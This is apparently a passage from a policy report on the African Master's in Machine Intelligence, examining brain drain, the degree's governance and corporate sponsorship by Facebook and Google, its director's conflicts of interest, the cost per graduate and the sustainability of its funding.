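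AIMS has itself encouraged this kind of work. *African Institute For Mathematical Sciences And Ishango Partner*, a joint announcement with the social enterprise Ishango, describes a three-month fellowship in Kigali during which data scientists work remotely for international organisations. *Addressing the Brain Drain* recounts that Ishango's founders hoped remote jobs would reverse the brain drain. The founders, who care about where people live, are describing much the same practice as the speakers in Kampala, who care about whom those people work for.

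There is little sign that many Africans are joining the top American AI laboratories. Launch Base Africa found none on OpenAI's core research team in 2025. It also reported that Meta's AI division had recently lost its only African researcher, although the same article names an Egyptian research engineer at Meta. But AMMI has produced at most about 200 graduates, so even if many of them joined these companies, they could go unnoticed among the thousands of employees.

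#### The "ten times" claim

Kenya's technology minister, Margaret Ndung'u, said that African postgraduates in AI were ten times more likely than Europeans to fill data analyst jobs in the global north. Business Today's *AI Revolution Sparks a New Wave of Brain-Drain in Africa* reports that she was referring to a study by Canada's International Development Research Centre. No study with that result has been found, so the statistic does not belong in this debate.

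The likely origin is AI4D's *AI in Africa* (2024), a slide presentation from a research programme that the centre helps to fund. It compares the number of AI postgraduates with the number of data analyst jobs advertised on LinkedIn, and finds 200 postgraduates per job in Africa against 20 in Europe. The tenfold gap measures how scarce jobs are at home, not migration north. The figure of 200 is also rough. AI4D had no count of African AI postgraduates, so it estimated the number from science and engineering graduates in three countries, assuming that AI's share of graduates matched its 3% share of publications.

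### What Africa gets back

The comparison is still useful for arguing that a shortage of jobs drives people away. AI4D found 17 times as many machine-learning engineering posts advertised in the European countries it studied as in the African ones. It warns that investing only in advanced skills is likely to add to "the pools of unemployed talent". This is a serious objection to AMMI's approach, though the 81% employment rate suggests that its own graduates have mostly avoided the problem. Agbeyangi and Lukose seem to contradict AI4D when they cite a survey in which 90% of African organisations said a lack of AI expertise was hurting them. Both could be right if employers want experienced people and graduates are looking for a first job.

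Graduates also leave because computing power is scarce. Agbeyangi and Lukose count about 256 data centres in Africa, compared with 540 in the United Kingdom, and note that the specialised chips needed to train advanced models are hard to find outside a few cities. Researchers who need these chips may have to join a foreign company or university, or rent the chips from one. Keeping those researchers at home would do little good if they lacked the equipment.

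People who leave often send money back. The newsletter Tech Safari's *Brain Drain or Brain Train* puts remittances from Africans abroad at more than $100 billion a year, more than the continent receives in aid. That total covers all migrants, and there is no estimate for AI specialists or AMMI alumni. Remittances also go mainly to families and do not replace a lecturer or senior engineer who has left.

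The newsletter adds that emigration can increase the supply of skills at home, citing a surge in US recruitment of Filipino nurses. In theory, the prospect of a job abroad persuades more people to train than eventually leave. This works only if they can find places to train. AMMI accepted about 6% of applicants, and its intake was shrinking, so any benefit would have to come through other universities.

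Mentoring is a more direct return, and graduates can do it from anywhere. AMMI reports that its alumni have mentored 669 students, or roughly three to five per graduate, depending on which count of graduates is right. It does not explain what the mentoring involved, so a few emails could count the same as a year of weekly meetings. Nor does it say whether the mentoring helped students into further study.

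The argument that graduates eventually return is plausible but incomplete. Alaagib's plan and Mabiala's year as a tutor show that some come back to teach, and the older AIMS figures suggest that most alumni live in Africa in the long run. But some may be unable to go home. Sudanese students were the largest national group at the Senegal campus, and one first-cohort graduate told AIMS that he wanted to use his training to improve farming in Sudan. War broke out there in April 2023, so if he is abroad now, his scholarship is unlikely to be the reason.

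To make return more likely, AI4D suggests contracts that rotate African recruits through a company's foreign offices on condition that they come home afterwards. Facebook's 2018 funding announcement included no such condition.

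## Whether the programme is independent and can last

Facebook attached no public condition about where AMMI's graduates should live. It is harder to tell whether Facebook or Google attached other conditions, because neither the companies nor AIMS has published the grant agreements. An independent programme appoints its own staff, sets its own curriculum, admits its own students and chooses its own research topics. A sponsor who can stop paying still has some influence over a programme that does all this. AIMS's reports partly show who makes these decisions at AMMI.

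### Who runs the degree

AIMS appoints its own leaders. According to the 2021 trustees' report of the AIMS-NEI Foundation (UK), the network's governing board picks the chief executive and approves every centre's plans and budgets. The five trustees named in the charity's 2025 report are a physicist, a law professor, two former executives of the African Development Bank and a vice-president of Dakar's chamber of commerce. None is listed with a post at Google or Meta. Some centres, including Senegal, also have local boards with seats for "representatives of partner organizations". The charity does not say which partners have held those seats.

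It is less clear who controls the curriculum. An academic council of nine scholars from African, Canadian and French institutions oversees what AIMS Senegal teaches. The centre's record of the council's June 2022 meeting to review the coming year mentions the centre's two mathematics options but not AMMI. The omission may be a minute-taking error. But if the council never reviewed AMMI, the degree's director and visiting lecturers decided its content with less outside scrutiny than AIMS's other degrees received. According to the 2021 trustees' report, AIMS designed all its master's degrees, including AMMI, with "the engagement and support of industry partners". Companies therefore had some part in the design, though the report doesn't name them or specify how large their part was.

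The sponsors have no visible role in admissions. AIMS advertised the places itself, as in *AIMS Invites Applications for the African Master’s in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Program* in The Guardian (Nigeria), and students applied directly to AMMI.

AMMI's lecturers have included both sponsors' employees and university staff. Facebook's *African Masters in Machine Intelligence* (2018) promised researchers as well as money, and AIMS Senegal later described the lecturers as senior researchers at very large companies such as Google and Facebook. MacKay says Marc Deisenroth of Imperial College London taught the first class its course on the foundations of machine learning, and Mabiala says researchers from both universities and industry taught him in 2024. Without a full list of courses and lecturers, nobody outside AMMI can work out the sponsors' share of the teaching.

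Free lecturers are valuable, but a company can withdraw them as easily as money. In 2019, AIMS set up a "College of Professors" to build a resident faculty and rely less on foreign volunteers, but AMMI seems to have kept using visiting lecturers.

Least is known about research topics. AMMI has not published a list of its students' projects, and AIMS has announced only one research contract with Google. AIMS Ghana's *AIMS partners with Google to pursue joint research interests* (2022) calls it a "Masters Sponsored Research Agreement", which means an umbrella contract for research, not a deal about a master's degree. Google signed another such agreement with an Austrian institute in 2025, under which it will fund research projects and collaborate on them (*ISTA and Google launch research collaboration*, 2025). A company naturally has a say in research it commissions, but the Ghana agreement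 would matter for AMMI's independence only if AMMI students did their projects under it, and AIMS Ghana does not say whether any did.

### Cissé's two jobs

Cissé, a former Facebook researcher, had the clearest conflict of interest because he directed AMMI while running Google's centre in Accra. AIMS did not hide this, and Pan African Visions gave both titles in its report of the launch. He kept both jobs until 2022, according to the World Governments Summit's *Moustapha Cissé*.

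For about four years, a Google manager directed a degree that Google helped to fund, and his centre at Google hired at least one of the degree's graduates. His two roles could conflict, because AMMI's students needed honest advice about all the jobs and doctorates open to them, while Google's centre needed recruits. A student who wanted to investigate errors in a Google product would have had to take the idea to a director paid by Google.

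A conflict of interest is a reason to look for interference, but no evidence of any has come to light. No student, lecturer or former employee appears to have said publicly that a sponsor vetoed a course, picked a student or blocked a project. This is only mildly reassuring, since graduates looking for work in a small field have good reasons to keep quiet. But AMMI's two sponsors were competitors, which would have made it awkward for either to treat the degree as its own. Cissé's position probably also helped AMMI, since few people could have persuaded both companies to pay and so many well-known researchers to fly to Kigali.

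That conflict ended when he left Google, but he now runs his own company. *Healthcare more than any other industry is a business of partnerships* (2024), an interview by IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, describes him as chief executive of Kera Health Platforms, a professor at AIMS and AMMI's director. In 2025 IFC proposed to invest up to $10 million in Kera, according to Launch Base Africa's *Ex-Google, AXA and MTN Execs Land $10M from IFC* (2025). Kera builds AI systems for health care in West Africa and could well want to hire AMMI graduates. His limited time may be a more pressing concern, since AIMS still called him AMMI's director in 2026. The degree relies on its founder's contacts, so it is vulnerable when he is busy running a company.

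### Influence without orders

Sponsors can shape a degree without telling anyone what to do. A student with a few months for a project will often take a problem and a dataset from a lecturer, and a lecturer from Google is likely to bring problems that interest Google. Students also copy the careers of people they admire, so if their best teacher works for Facebook, a job there may seem like the natural reward for being good at the subject. The software used in class can have a similar effect, though a weak one while the tools are free and open.

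Self-censorship is hard to detect because it can happen without any warning from a sponsor. A student hoping for a residency at Google has a reason to avoid criticising the company, and so does an administrator hoping to renew its grant. This is plausible, but nobody has studied whether it happened at AMMI. A study could start with the titles of students' projects. If none of the projects over seven years examined a sponsor's products critically, that would be worth explaining.

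Two studies looked at corporate money elsewhere in the field. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. Among those who worked on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, large technology companies had funded more than half. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Birhane and colleagues, studied 100 highly cited papers from two of the field's main conferences and found that the share with corporate ties rose from 43% in 2008/09 to 79% in 2018/19.

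Neither result carries over to AMMI. Both studies measured how common corporate ties were, not whether the ties changed anyone's conclusions. They also dealt with established researchers and influential papers, mostly in rich countries, while AMMI teaches beginners mathematics and programming that would be much the same whoever paid. An established professor in California can apply for other grants, but AMMI may have had no other sponsor. That would make AMMI more exposed to pressure, even if a sponsor has less to gain from influencing a basic course.

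Replacing company lecturers with professors would not necessarily free AMMI from corporate influence because, according to the studies, many professors in the field have company funding too.

### Refusing the money

*Wired* reported in May 2021 that Black in AI, which supports black researchers in the field, would no longer accept Google's sponsorship, along with two similar groups, Queer in AI and Widening NLP. They were protesting against Google's treatment of its own researchers, including Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of Black in AI. She said Google had fired her, while the company said she had resigned.

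The refusal shows that a group can value Google's support and still give it up on principle. AIMS would find this much harder. Black in AI mainly runs workshops and mentoring, which it can scale down for a year if money is short. AMMI houses and feeds its students for ten months, so if it lost a sponsor, it could have to cancel a year's class.

The Deep Learning Indaba, which Birhane once criticised, has taken a middle course. It has accepted money from Google DeepMind since 2017, but its 2024 impact report lists donors and opens with an appeal for more donors (Deep Learning Indaba, 2025).

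### What a graduate cost

How long AMMI can last depends on what it costs, and the only figure available is Facebook's $4 million. Dividing that by the number of graduates gives the following range of funding per graduate.

| Number of graduates | Where the number comes from | Facebook's money per graduate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | AIMS's rounded figure for mid-2022 | $40,000 |
| 144 | The trustees' 2025 count | About $27,800 |
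| 200 | A rounded figure from Kera's publicity | $20,000 |

The last row is based on a company biography in an IFC press release, which credits AMMI with "over 200 AI professionals". That figure is a little high but may be closer to the truth than 144, which already looked out of date. The 2021 trustees' report adds to that doubt because it records 78 AMMI graduates for 2020–21 alone. Subtracting those and the first class from 144 leaves only about 36 graduates for all later classes. If AMMI's stated graduation rate holds for every known class, the real number is about 190, and Facebook's share comes to about $21,000 per graduate.

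These figures leave out whatever Google and AIMS paid and the teaching that sponsors provided for free, so the full cost per graduate was higher. They are also based on what Facebook promised, which may be more than it paid.

DeepMind's grant for AI for Science, the newer AIMS degree in South Africa, gives a rough idea of what AMMI might cost. Hypertext, a South African technology site, reported that DeepMind would give up to $4.5 million to support 160 students over four years, or about $28,000 each, covering scholarships, equipment and computing. At that rate, an AMMI class of 15 would cost about $420,000 a year, roughly a tenth of what the five host governments together gave the whole AIMS network in 2024–25. That is expensive for a mathematics institute, but a government or large foundation could easily afford it if it wanted to keep AMMI open.

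### Google's newer grants

AI for Science grew while AMMI shrank. The trustees counted 45 graduates from AI for Science in 2024–25 and 74 in total. They recorded none from AMMI that year. AIMS South Africa's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) calls AI for Science a companion to AMMI, and no document shows that Google moved money from one to the other. Still, a donor already paying for one AI master's degree at AIMS might see less need for a second.

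The terms of this newer grant are easier to find. DeepMind's researchers mentor the students, but AIMS South Africa built its own admissions portal to test applicants in mathematics, problem-solving and coding. AIMS offers the places directly, according to a Google DeepMind scholarships page. The company keeps more control over a related scholarship scheme in several other countries. There, it selects the universities and they nominate the students, according to the IIE, the American institute that administers the awards.

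But AI for Science has the same weakness as AMMI. Opportunity Desk (2025), a scholarship listings site, says DeepMind's donation pays for 40 scholars a year for four years, starting in September 2023, so the class that began in 2026 is the last it covers. AIMS South Africa planned for 90 taught master's students a year. If DeepMind does not renew its donation, the centre will have to find another donor or lose almost half its intake.

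Google has meanwhile widened its support. DeepMind reports that three other African universities have used its money for more than 40 postgraduate scholarships since 2020. In July 2025 Google announced $37 million for AI in Africa, most of it for food security, with smaller sums for skills, African languages and university research. It has also committed $4 million to university teaching of AI through AIMS and the FATE Foundation, a Nigerian charity, and that work expanded to South Africa in November 2026. The two announcements may overlap, so adding them together could count some money twice.

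For African universities, this is better than one sponsored degree on one campus. Lecturers who learn to teach the subject can carry on after a grant ends, provided their universities pay them and own the course materials. The benefit to AIMS is less clear. Google has now supported AMMI, a second master's degree, a research agreement and a teaching programme there. If the company changed its strategy, all four could end at about the same time, so AIMS will hesitate to offend it.

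### Other funders and their conditions

Public and charitable donors have no product to sell, but they can also steer AIMS towards their own priorities. Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for training and research in climate science, and AIMS reports German support for research chairs. The Mastercard Foundation agreed in 2014 to support 30% of all admitted students, along with teacher training in Cameroon. The University of Waterloo in Canada gives AIMS money in return for guest teaching posts for its staff.

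Google and Meta have more to gain commercially from a curriculum that suited them than a Canadian development agency does. The agency doesn't compete for machine-learning engineers or sell AI services to African governments, so it would be unlikely to make money from such a curriculum. Public money is therefore safer for AMMI's independence, though not necessarily for its survival.

AIMS has lost major funding before. The Canadian centre's climate project, which was the main source of income for AIMS's British charity, ended in 2023. The charity's register entry, *The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, shows annual income falling from £2.97 million in 2020 to £51,295 in 2025. The Mastercard Foundation's first scholarship programme ended in 2021, and AIMS did not sign the long-term agreement for the next one until August 2024. The trustees say they want to improve the timing of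 host governments' contributions, which suggests that these also arrive late. They rate the risk of failing to raise enough money for the charity as high.

An endowment would protect AMMI best, because a donor who has handed over the capital can't threaten to withhold next year's payment. But it would need far more money up front. If AIMS had invested Facebook's $4 million and spent 4% of it each year, it would have had $160,000 annually, enough to fund five or six students a year indefinitely at what DeepMind paid per student. A class of 15 would need an endowment of about $10.5 million, and a class of 40 about $28 million. Facebook's money instead paid for a few large classes quickly. That was defensible given how few Africans were in the field in 2018, but it left AMMI needing a new donor within a few years.

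Mixed funding is more realistic. AIMS could cap any one company's share of the budget, perhaps at a third, and ask host governments or the Mastercard Foundation to pay for a core class that would continue if every company left. It could also ask companies to pay more of its overheads, since it builds its reserves partly from the administrative costs it recovers from grants. AIMS says it has a plan to diversify its income but has not said what that means for AMMI.

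Universities with more bargaining power already negotiate the terms of Google's funding. Jeff Warner, who oversees sponsored projects at the University of California, Irvine, told colleagues in 2026 that Google had changed the terms of a grant competition to address some of the university's concerns. He also instructed applicants to add the full 57% for indirect costs. AIMS is much smaller and needs the money more, so it would probably get less by negotiating. It could improve its chances by bargaining jointly with other African institutions that Google funds.

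AIMS could publish the contracts at almost no cost, with any personal information removed, and publish the terms of future grants when it signs them. The 2021 trustees' report says that AIMS manages the charity's restricted grants "strictly in accordance with the terms and conditions" its donors set, so written terms for AMMI very likely exist. They would show whether a sponsor could approve staff, review publications, obtain students' details or stop paying early.
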